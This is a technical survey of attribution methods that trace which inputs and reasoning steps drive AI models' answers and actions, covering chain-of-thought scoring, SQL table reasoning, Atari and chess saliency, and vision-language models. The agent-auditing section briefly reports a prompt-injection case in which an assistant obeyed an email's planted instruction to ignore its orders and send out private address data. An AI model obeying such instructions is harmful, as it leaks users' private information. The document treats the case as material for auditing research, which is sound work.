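The evidence that receiver heads matter for reasoning is modest. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads reduced accuracy from 64 percent to 28 percent when the disabled heads were receiver heads, and to 37 percent when they were mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49 percent and 53 percent respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 32 problems. A sentence's position also affects its score, because later sentences have more earlier text competing with them for attention.

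*Attention suppression* is a more direct test. It blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. On the binary problem, this linked the sentence questioning the answer of 20 to the later discovery of a discrepancy between 19 and 20, and linked both to the model's attempts to explain the discrepancy.

To compare these methods with resampling, the researchers needed to know how much each sentence affected both the answer and later sentences. They calculated how much more often a later sentence, or one like it, appeared when the earlier one was present. In a problem about printing page numbers, for example, the calculation "187 − 98 = 89" made the model 24 percentage points more likely to remark on the large difference.

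The methods agreed only weakly. The rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver-head scores and 0.20 for attention suppression, and those two had a correlation of 0.19 with each other. *Thought Anchors* describes the 0.22 as weak to moderate but considers the 0.20 substantial, because resampling is noisy and measures partly different things from attention suppression. For instance, attention suppression measures direct influence, while resampling measures total influence. Their correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct influence probably makes up more of the total.

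The correlations were positive in nearly every trace, so the methods seem to share some signal. But a correlation of 0.2 is too low for an analyst to substitute one method for another when looking for the most important step in a particular trace.

### Scoring the steps of a fixed trace

AttriCoT, the method from Wei and colleagues, leaves the trace as it is and asks how each line depends on the lines before it. For line $y_t$ of the output, it fits the equation

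$$\overline{\log P}(y_t) = \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau) + \gamma_t.$$

The left side is the average log-probability of the line's tokens. Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The $\alpha$ weights are the scores for the units of the prompt, the $\beta$ weights are the scores for the earlier steps, and $\gamma$ is a constant. For R2 in the pencil problem, the equation has four $\alpha$ weights (for P1 to P4) and one $\beta$ weight (for R1).

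By default, AttriCoT removes each unit once and re-scores all the later lines in the same run. A text of 150 units therefore takes about 150 runs. By comparison, generating 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences would produce 14,400, many of them thousands of tokens long.

With these default removals, the equation gives the same result as leave-one-out. It has as many unknowns as distinct observations, so unless the analyst adds a penalty, each weight is the fall in log-probability when that unit is missing. AttriCoT therefore shares leave-one-out's weakness with duplicates. If the model follows R1 with "So she bought 36 pencils", removing either sentence alone may barely affect R2.

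A version called AttriCoT-2x also removes random pairs of units, which could reveal such duplicates. But a text of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, so a random sample of 100 has only about a 2 percent chance of including any particular pair. On GSM8K, the extra removals improved the results by less than 1 percent.

Wei and colleagues compared rankings by deleting up to 20 percent of the units before each line and measuring how much the line's log-probability fell. In the GSM8K results below, higher numbers mean larger falls, and "DS" marks models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

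| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Attention suppression, without logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Attention suppression, with logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Best ranking by a prompted model | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

The paper summarises the gains as up to 15 to 30 percent over attention suppression and 70 to 165 percent over prompting. In its table, the gains over the best version of each alternative are 3 to 19 percent for attention suppression and 41 to 131 percent for prompting. AttriCoT also led in all but one comparison on four other datasets. With Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, AttriCoT scored 291.7 and attention suppression scored 292.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

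*Thought Anchors* describes taking the logarithm of the change at each token before averaging, but its published code does not. This difference can reverse how two sentences rank. Suppose a target line has two tokens. Blocking sentence X changes the predictions for them by 4 and 0.001, while blocking sentence Y changes both by 0.1. The plain average ranks X first, at about 2.0 against 0.1. The average logarithm ranks Y first, at −2.3 against −2.8. In arithmetic, a sentence often matters because it determines one number, so the plain average seems more appropriate.

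The test also favours AttriCoT, because the test and AttriCoT both remove text and measure the probability of the same words. Attention suppression instead measures changes in the model's predictions across its whole vocabulary. A 3 percent lead on this test is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

### Credit for the last step

When the target is the final answer, scores from a fixed trace tend to be highest for the last step. In *What Really Counts?*, Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025) used ContextCite to score the steps that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote for school maths problems in five languages. In every language, the step just before the answer scored highest most often.

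They also fitted a straight line to the scores across the steps. A larger slope means that scores rise more steeply from the first step to the last.

| Language | Accuracy | Slope, correct answers | Slope, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.2% | 5.24 | 6.54 |
| French | 48.8% | 4.59 | 4.47 |
| German | 37.6% | 4.98 | 5.27 |
| Chinese | 35.2% | 4.96 | 4.44 |
| Bengali | 3.6% | 9.31 | 12.73 |

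Ferrao and colleagues call the emphasis on the final step excessive and suggest that it raises doubts about whether the written reasoning is faithful, which seems too strong. The final step usually contains the answer, so, like R2 in the pencil problem, it would get most of the direct credit even if the model had needed every earlier step to write it.

The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Bengali has by far the steepest slopes, but the model answered only about nine of the 250 Bengali questions correctly. Its Bengali responses averaged 1.04 steps, and a slope requires at least two. The analysis excluded 46 percent of English responses because they didn't follow the required format. Incorrect answers had steeper slopes in three languages and shallower ones in two, which is weak evidence that errors come from relying too much on the last step.

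### How few steps are enough

Another approach is to find the smallest set of steps that still leads to the answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, did this for five models on two sets of maths problems. They required a set of steps to meet two conditions. With only those steps in place, the model had to answer correctly in at least four of five attempts. The steps also had to be text that the model might plausibly have written, which they measured as

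$$\text{attainability} = 1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(\text{subset}) - \text{PPL}(\text{full trace})}{\text{PPL}(\text{bare answer}) - \text{PPL}(\text{full trace})}.$$

PPL stands for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. If the full trace has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer has 12 and the subset has 4, the subset's attainability is 0.8, which just meets the threshold. This condition prevents the method from choosing a single sentence that reveals the answer.

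The method first shortened each trace to the earliest part that was enough for the correct answer. It then removed steps one at a time, keeping each removal if the remaining steps still met both conditions. Three versions of the method removed steps in different orders. When the order was based on gradients, the remaining steps made up 18 to 31 percent of the shortened trace, depending on the model and dataset.

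Random order left 22 to 33 percent, and an order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro from the text alone left 31 to 43 percent. Gradients beat random order in nine of ten comparisons, but by no more than four percentage points, and random order beat Gemini's order in all ten. Random order had the advantage of considering every step for removal, but it took much longer to run.

The success of random order suggests that many traces contain several small sets of steps, each of which would be enough. If the pencil trace stated the 36 twice, the method could remove either sentence, and the other would then look essential. A step's absence from the final set therefore doesn't show that it was unimportant. Nikankin and colleagues also tried removing or replacing one step at a time, and in the vast majority of cases this had no meaningful effect on whether the model answered correctly.

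Before the search, they deleted any step that was enough for the answer by itself, since otherwise the search might keep only the last line. In the pencil trace, this would probably remove R2, the step that ContextCite would rank first, so the two methods would disagree about R2 by design. They also discarded traces that no longer led to the correct answer after this deletion, including about two-thirds of the correct traces from the smallest model on the larger dataset.

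Nikankin and colleagues then asked whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a step, show whether the step is important. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to separate the steps that remained at the end from those dropped in the first round. The probe was right about 80 percent of the time or more, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gemini, which could see only the text, reached at most 60 percent. The probe used only the step and the text before it, so the information was present before the model wrote anything that depended on the step.

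The result could be circular, because gradients helped to choose the labels, but probes trained on labels from random-order removal still reached 75 to 83 percent. Leaving out all the steps of intermediate importance made the task easier. The reported figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from the point in training that scored best on the evaluation data. A probe can read importance from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it reasons.

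Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, likewise report that only a small fraction of a long trace contributes meaningfully to the answer. They add up the Integrated Gradients scores in each segment and check whether those scores have the same sign. For training, they select segments with high totals but a mixture of positive and negative scores, which they take to indicate reflection. A straightforward calculation that consistently supports the answer could therefore rank below a passage in which the model weighs alternatives. This criterion may be useful for choosing training data, but it is a poor guide to which steps were needed to reach the answer.

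### Steps written after the answer has settled

A long trace often continues well after the model could have given its final answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning and recorded their confidence. Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces this rise the commitment boundary.

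The point at which stopping the model early would no longer change its answer depended mainly on which model it was. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after only 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The text after it often still included hedging and rechecking.

These figures rely on forced answers, so they miss the effects of planning, as the forced-answer measure does. The boundary shows when the model could first give its final answer with confidence, but an earlier sentence may have determined that answer. The analysis also covers only traces in which reasoning clearly helped, because Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could solve without it.

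To test whether the later text mattered, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a set of harder competition problems, and forced the model to answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Numbers changed | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. When Scalena and colleagues changed numbers after the boundary, the model could still read the correct reasoning before it. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, so no later check could correct the errors. Changing half of the later numbers also changed the answer in 28 percent of cases. Their description of the later text as having "little to no influence" on the answer fits the result with 20 percent of the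 numbers changed much better than this one.

They also trained a probe to detect the boundary from the model's activations and stop the reasoning there. On MATH problems, stopping at the probe's first signal cut reasoning tokens by 39 percent but kept only 89 percent of the full trace's accuracy. Waiting for five consecutive signals cut tokens by 26 percent and kept 98 percent of the accuracy. Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the probe stopping too early.

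## Highlighting in tables, games and tool use

In written reasoning, it is often unclear where one step ends and which information it used. Both are easier to determine when each step is an operation or an action, such as a database query, a move in a game or a command to another program, because the analyst knows exactly what each step did.

### Answering questions with database queries

Plan-of-SQLs answers questions about tables by running SQL queries. Nguyen and colleagues limit each of its steps to a plain-English instruction with at most one condition on at most one column.

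The main example is a table of the ten games the Kentucky Wildcats football team played in 1947. The system has to judge whether the Wildcats kept their opponents scoreless in four games. The "opponents" column lists the points the other team scored.

| Step in the plan | Main part of the query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order the table by "opponents" | `ORDER BY opponents ASC` | All ten games, lowest score first |
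| Select rows where "opponents" is 0 | `WHERE opponents = 0` | Games 2, 4, 5 and 9 |
| Return TRUE if there are 4 rows | `COUNT(*) = 4` | TRUE |

To produce the highlights, the system adds a column of row numbers before running each query, then checks which numbers remain. It also searches the query for column names. In the second step, the rows for games 2, 4, 5 and 9 turn yellow and their four zeros turn green. Each step's description appears above its highlighted table.

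These highlights record which rows each query kept and which columns it named, so they involve no estimation. Two earlier systems, Chain-of-Table and DATER, show why this is useful. Both let a language model pick the rows, and both picked game 3, in which the opponent scored 7, along with the four correct rows. They still gave the right answer, but a reader cannot tell why game 3 was included or whether it had any effect.

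Even an exact record can give the wrong impression of what the answer depends on. *Understanding Attribution Explanations*, an instruction page for a study of these highlights, describes the green cells as the information needed to verify the statement. But the answer also depends on the six scores that aren't green. If the opponent in game 3 had scored 0 instead of 7, the count would have been five and the answer FALSE. The first step, however, had no effect on the answer, because the second would have selected the same rows whatever order they were in.

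The coloured tables also don't show why the planner, the language model that wrote the steps, tested for exactly four games instead of at least four. The planner read the whole table before writing the plan, so cells that no query selected may have influenced the plan. To investigate this, an analyst would have to score the planner's inputs with the plan as the target.

Most mistakes come from the planner. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, faulty plans caused 95 percent of the errors on TabFact, a set of statements to judge true or false, and 76 percent on WikiTQ, a set of questions about tables. A typical faulty plan omits a condition, such as the name of the player in the statement. Highlights can help a careful reader notice that no step used the player column.

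The other errors occurred when a query failed to run and the language model answered directly from the table. The system answered this way for 3 percent of TabFact statements and 14 percent of WikiTQ questions. The claim that the explanations are completely faithful cannot apply to these answers, because no query produced them.

### Accuracy on table questions

Nguyen and colleagues compared Plan-of-SQLs with several other approaches. Text-to-SQL writes one query for the whole question. Binder writes programs that can call a language model, while DATER and Chain-of-Table simplify the input table and then have a language model answer the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

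| Method | TabFact, GPT-3.5 | WikiTQ, GPT-3.5 | TabFact, GPT-4o-mini | WikiTQ, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.5 | 51.8 | 71.2 | 49.2 |
| Text-to-SQL | 64.7 | 52.9 | – | – |
| DATER | 78.0 | 52.8 | 81.0 | 58.8 |
| Binder | 79.2 | 56.7 | 84.6 | 58.9 |
| Chain-of-Table | 80.2 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 55.6 |
| Plan-of-SQLs | 78.3 | 54.8 | 82.7 | 59.3 |

Plan-of-SQLs is about as accurate as the less transparent systems. It also needs only four language model calls per question, compared with up to 25 for Chain-of-Table, 50 for Binder and 100 for DATER.

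However, its narrow lead on WikiTQ seems to depend on a different kind of planning. In a separate comparison, the same 59.3 percent is the accuracy of a version that writes one step at a time, after seeing the table from the previous step. When the model wrote the whole plan at the start, as in the Wildcats example, accuracy was 48.9 percent, slightly below that of a direct answer. Planning one step at a time also makes the explanation less complete, because the planner reads a new table before every step and the highlights don't show which parts of that table influenced the step.

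Accuracy also depends on running the queries in a database. When a language model transformed the tables instead, accuracy fell to 27.1 percent on WikiTQ, but only to 79.8 percent on TabFact.

The evidence that Plan-of-SQLs handles large tables better than other systems is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues report 47.8 percent accuracy on the largest third of WikiTQ tables, and contrast this with 6 to 45 percent for the other systems. But that third includes tables as small as 1,307 tokens, while the other systems' scores are for tables of more than 4,000 tokens.

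### Highlighting the screen in Atari games

Researchers highlighted the inputs to game-playing agents before language models became common. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results, and many choose their moves from the screen image. A highlight on such an image is usually called a saliency map.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's preferences changed:

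$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij})\big\|^2.$$

Here $\pi$ is the list of raw scores the agent gives its possible actions, $I$ is the original image, and $I'_{ij}$ is the image with a blur centred on pixel $(i,j)$. The method uses a blur because covering the patch with a grey square would add edges that were not in the game.

In Pong, a simple tennis game, the map highlighted the agent's paddle but not the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of movements that beat this opponent. That may be right, but the agent could also have been following the ball from memory. The method blurred only the current image, and the agent had a memory of earlier ones, so blurring the ball in one image might have had little effect.

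A second experiment provides better evidence for the method. The researchers trained agents to copy an expert agent and added pixels to the screen that revealed the expert's move. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. The two groups appeared to play alike, but saliency maps showed that only the first relied on the added pixels. After 31 students watched videos of two of these agents playing Breakout, 36 percent correctly chose the control agent's strategy as more robust, rising to 58 percent after they watched the same videos with saliency maps.

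### Explaining a particular chess move

Greydanus and colleagues' score counts changes in the agent's preference for any action, including those it did not take. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) wanted to explain only the chosen move. Their method, SARFA, removes one chess piece at a time and combines two measures.

The first is *specificity*, or how much the removal hurts the chosen move compared with the alternatives. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value the agent expects from move $a$ in position $s$. The method converts these values into shares that add up to 1, then measures how far the share of the chosen move $\hat a$ falls in the new position $s'$:

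$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

The second is *relevance*, or whether the removal leaves the other moves' values in the same proportions. The method calculates shares again without the chosen move and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between the new and old shares. The final score $S$ is high only if both measures are high:

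$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Suppose an agent has three legal moves with values of 3, 1 and 1, and plays the first. The table shows what might happen when different pieces are removed.

| Piece removed | New values | Fall in value of chosen move | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 |
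| Pawn | 3, 4, 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Losing the queen makes every move worse by the same amount, so it doesn't explain why the agent preferred this one. An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues would highlight the queen anyway, because it uses only the fall in the chosen move's value. The knight scores highest because only the chosen move depends on it. The pawn matters only because removing it makes another move attractive. The relevance measure lowers the pawn's score for this reason, but only to 0.59.

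The scores also depend on the units of $Q$. If the agent expressed the same values in hundredths, as 300, 100 and 100, the chosen move's share would be almost exactly 1, and it would often stay almost exactly 1 after a piece was removed.

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps helped people solve chess puzzles. They showed 15 puzzles to 40 players rated 1600 to 2000, roughly the level of good club players. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with one from SARFA or an earlier method.

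| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

The paper describes the Iyer maps as slightly better than no map, but in its own results, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map. A poor highlight can therefore hurt performance a great deal. SARFA's advantage is harder to interpret as evidence of faithfulness, because its maps explained the move of a strong chess program, Stockfish, and so gave players a hint about the solution. A map could provide a good hint by marking the right pieces even if it misrepresented how Stockfish chose the move.

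Puri and colleagues also list cases that the method misses. It can't highlight an empty square, although a chess move often depends on an open path. Because it removes one piece at a time, it can also overlook two pieces that guard the same square, just as leave-one-out overlooks a fact stated twice.

### Testing a saliency map by changing the game

A saliency map shows where an agent's output is sensitive to the image, but people often use it to support much broader claims about the agent's strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 saliency-based claims about agents, but only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

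Atrey and colleagues argued that such claims should be tested by changing the game itself. Blurring or covering pixels can produce an image that would never occur in play, and the agent's response to it may reveal little about its strategy. They instead used Toybox, a set of Atari games in which researchers can move objects and change the score.

Their first test used Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the wall, and people had taken this as evidence that agents aim for tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The agent may still have learned to use tunnels in particular places, but the maps don't support the general claim that it aims for them.

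The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues held the score constant, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees but hardly altered the saliency of the score. The score evidently mattered, as the map indicated, but the strength of the highlight gave little indication of how a change to the score would affect the agent.

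The third test examined the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach. Across 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant relationship between distance and saliency, but in opposite directions. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had no clear effect on the saliency of any of them.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. This seems right, although they tested only one trained agent in each game. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) later compared the methods with one another. Even with better maps, researchers would still need to test claims about an agent's strategy.

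### Tracing an agent's action to its history

Language model agents act by calling tools, such as programs that read email or cancel bookings. Before each action, the model receives a history that may include instructions, user messages, tool results, stored memories and its own earlier reasoning. An explanation of the action has to show which of these led to it.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay the history one component at a time. After each component $C_i$, they measure the probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took. The component's score is the increase it produces:

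$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}).$$

The order of the history therefore affects the scores. In the pencil problem, the size of a box may not make R1 more likely until the context also includes the number of boxes Ana bought. P2 would then get the credit for both facts because it comes second. If the prompt stated one fact twice, the first copy would get the credit, whereas context length probing would credit the last.

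Within the highest-scoring components, the method ranks individual sentences. It adds the fall in log-probability when sentence $s$ is missing to the difference between having only that sentence and having the full context $C$. The terms for the full context cancel, leaving

$$\phi_s = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s).$$

The score compares the support from one sentence with the support from everything else. This helps when a fact is repeated, because each copy can score well by supporting the action on its own, even if removing that copy changes nothing.

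In one case, an assistant read an email containing instructions to ignore its previous orders and send out private address data, and it complied. The method gave its highest scores to the email and to the planted instruction in it. In another, a delivery agent moved a parcel to a garage after a user reported a storm. The agent's own updated memory of the weather scored highest, above the user's message. As with R2 in the pencil problem, the most recent statement of a fact received more credit than its origin.

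Qian and colleagues tested the sentence scores on eight histories they constructed, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five chose. The method's top sentence was among them 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference could be just two cases. The test measures agreement with human judgement, which may not match what caused the action.

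### Asking about one part of an action

An action can involve several decisions with different origins. Suppose the pencil model is an agent that uses a tool to change Ana's stock record to 30. One auditor might ask why it changed the record at all, and the answer could be an instruction from Ana. Another might ask where the 30 came from, and the answer is the sums. A single ranking of the history can't answer both questions well.

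Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, include the auditor's question in the calculation. They do not need access to the model that acted, because a small open model reads the history instead. The method has five steps:

1. Describe an alternative action that leaves out whatever the question asks about. If the question is where a reservation number came from, the alternative proceeds without committing to that number.
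2. Give the small model the history and ask it to choose between the real action and the alternative, labelled A and B. Measure how strongly it favours the real one, then swap the labels and average the two results to get $J$.
3. Calculate how sensitive $J$ is to each token, by adding up the absolute values of its gradient.
4. Give more weight to tokens that resemble the question.
5. Combine the token scores within each message or other unit of the history.

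If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $R_i$ is its similarity to the question, the scores for token $i$ and for a unit $h$ of $n$ tokens are

$$w_i = \Big\|\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i}\Big\|_1 e^{R_i/\tau}, \qquad \sigma_h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i \in h} w_i.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ is a compromise between adding the scores, which favours long messages, and averaging them, which can hide a few important words. $\tau$ controls how much resemblance to the question matters. Two of the three small models used $\tau = 0.1$, which gives a token with a similarity of 0.3 about seven times the weight of an equally sensitive token with a similarity of 0.1. For these two models, a message could rank highly largely because its words are similar to those in the question.

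The full system runs three small models. If they agree on the most likely source, it accepts that source. Otherwise, another language model chooses among their top candidates. The system then selects up to four later units that may have carried the information from the source to the action.

To test it, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about which policy an agent's action followed, where a value came from, how a failure spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.6 drafted the annotations and people checked them. The results below are for 1,041 questions about agents running on GPT-4.1. F1 combines precision and recall for the units between the source and the action.

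| Method | Correct source | F1 for intermediate units | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 64.5% | 67.5% | 7.4 |
| One small model, Granite 3.3-2B | 57.3% | 66.3% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 60.4% | 68.6% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 57.1% | 54.7% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 55.6% | 64.1% | 36.9 |

The small models did well for their size, but the system chose the wrong source for more than a third of the questions. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.6, the newer model that drafted the annotations. Including it would have been unfair to the other methods, but without it or a similar model, the results don't show how the system compares with newer models. Every question has exactly one correct source, so the benchmark doesn't test values like Ana's 30, which combines three facts.

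In a more revealing experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the history and action the same and changed only the question. They scored each ranking by the reciprocal of the correct source's position, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. The average was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague question about the action's source, and 0.36 with a question about a different aspect of the action. When they marked the last set of rankings against the correct source for the new question, the average was 0.70, so the method was clearly responding to what the auditor asked.

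Liu and colleagues state that the method traces the basis of an action in the visible history, not the acting model's internal computation. It therefore does not establish what caused the action. In their tests on agents with open weights, when used as scorers, some of the small models found the annotated sources better than the acting model did. This makes sense if the task is to find where information appears in a record, but it would be odd if the annotations reflected what had influenced the acting model.

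### When an agent's reasoning contradicts its history

When an agent reasons before acting, its reasoning can cause an action that the visible history doesn't support. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied agents that had to move files without touching any that were locked. The locks changed over time, so the agents had to work out the current state from their history. They gave the agents reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value, and the agents followed that reasoning even when it contradicted their own history.

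An auditor who traced such an action to the lock's latest entry in the history would find the correct fact but not the reason for the action. To find the reason, the auditor would have to include the agent's reasoning among the eligible inputs and check it against the history.

Mouseli and Moayedi also found that writing reasoning just before an action prevented more violations than keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt. When a later event made an old note wrong, agents that did not reason again responded little to the event. A highlight on the outdated note could accurately explain those agents' mistakes, even though the correct information appeared later in the history.

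## Highlighting in images and charts

Answering a question about an image can take several steps, each depending on a different part of the image. To find the colour of "the cube to the right of the large metal sphere", a system has to locate the sphere and then find the cube to its right. A highlight for the answer alone might mark the cube but not the sphere, much as a direct highlight for the pencil answer leaves out P1.

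### A mask for every step

*Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that produces a separate highlight for most of its steps. The system translates a question about an image into a chain of small neural networks called modules, each trained for one operation, such as finding metal objects or shifting attention to the right. Most modules output only an attention mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that marks the relevant part of the image. The next module multiplies the image features by this mask, so it has to use the highlight.

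The masks were tested by checking whether the centre of each highlighted region fell on the right object in computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Recall was 0.86 but precision was only 0.41, mainly because of faint attention on the empty background. A penalty on unnecessary attention raised recall to 0.92 and precision to 0.90, and a finer grid raised them to 0.99 and 0.98.

The penalty made the highlights cleaner but did not make the answers more accurate. Accuracy was 98.7 percent at first, 98.5 percent with the penalty, and 99.1 percent with both changes. Later modules could already ignore the stray attention.

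The masks also helped find faults. After training on scenes in which cubes came in only four colours, the "cube" module missed a cyan cube. The system identified shapes correctly 90 percent of the time in familiar colours but 22 percent in unfamiliar ones. However, the modules that read off a colour or compare two objects produce no mask, so the masks don't show the last part of the reasoning.

### Comparing models with eye movements

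Most visual question-answering models have no such modules. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (*AiR*, 2020) measured whether these models' attention still covers the objects needed at each step. They broke questions about photographs into operations such as selecting, relating and comparing. For example, answering a question about the bag to the left of a girl in jeans requires finding the jeans, then the girl, then the bag.

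Their score first standardizes the attention map $A$ by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. It then averages the result over the box $B$ around an object:

$$\text{AiR-E}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \frac{A(x) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If attention averages 0.2 over the whole image, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and averages 0.5 inside the girl's box, the girl scores 3 because her box is three standard deviations above the image average. When an operation needs only one set of objects, its score is that of the highest-scoring object, so a model can score well on "select the chairs" by attending to a single chair. When an operation needs several sets, as in a comparison, its score is the average across them.

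For comparison, 20 people wore a headset that tracked their eyes while they looked at each image for three seconds and then answered.

| Source of attention | Scores across eight operations |
|---|---|
| People who answered correctly | 2.26 to 4.17 |
| People who answered incorrectly | 1.36 to 2.51 |
| Models attending to detected objects | 1.05 to 3.24 |
| Models attending to a grid of locations | −0.17 to 0.73 |

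The comparison slightly favours people because each human map combines many participants' eye movements, which evens out individual distractions. For models that used a grid, attention to the right objects also had little relation to answering correctly, and for some operations the correlation was negative.

People who answered correctly tended to look at the objects for the early steps between one and two seconds in, and at those for the later steps between two and three seconds in. Models with several attention maps mostly attended to the objects for the third or fourth step from the start. Chen and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming, and training one model to follow the steps raised its accuracy from 51.3 to 53.5 percent. *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) later added training to distinguish correct from incorrect attention patterns. But a model receives the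 whole image at once, so it doesn't have to attend to the jeans before the girl. The score measures whether attention matches what the question requires, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### Why words outrank image patches

Current vision-language models divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token alongside the words. Suppose a photograph of a box labelled "12 pencils" replaces P1 in the pencil problem, and the model writes "Each box holds 12" before R1. The photograph then influences the answer through that sentence, so a direct score will give most of the credit to the words.

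*Tracing the Evidence* describes a case in which a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but neither information flow routes nor FlashTrace ranked any image patch among the ten most influential tokens. Many of the top-ranked tokens were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. In another analysis, the image received only 0.7 percent of the answer's direct credit. Its share rose to 1.6 percent when the analysis included paths of up to two links, 6.2 percent with up to eight, and 8.5 percent with all paths.

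Besides the problem of indirect influence, raw scores for patches and words may not be comparable. The paper's method, VTRACE, addresses both problems in three stages.

The first stage scores the direct link from each token to every later one. At each layer, attention head $h$ draws a vector $f_i^{(h)}$ from token $i$. VTRACE subtracts the average vector for that token's modality, meaning all the image patches or all the words in the prompt. It then measures how closely the remainder $\tilde f_i^{(h)}$ aligns with $\Delta_j$, the total change that attention makes at a later token $j$:

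$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{\big[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(h)} \langle \tilde f_i^{(h)}, \Delta_j\rangle\big]_+}{\|\Delta_j\|}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $L$ is the number of layers, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero.

Suppose three patches send the vectors (5, 1), (5, 0) and (5, −1) with equal attention, and the total change is (4, 3). Their alignments with that change are 4.6, 4.0 and 3.4, so they look almost equally important. Subtracting the average vector, (5, 0), from each reduces the alignments to 0.6, 0 and −0.6, and only the first patch keeps any credit. The subtraction separates the patches well but discards what they have in common. If the answer is "blue" because the whole picture shows blue sky, that shared part could be what mattered.

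### Adding every path through the reasoning

The second stage adds up all direct and indirect paths, as CAGE does:

$$R = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}.$$

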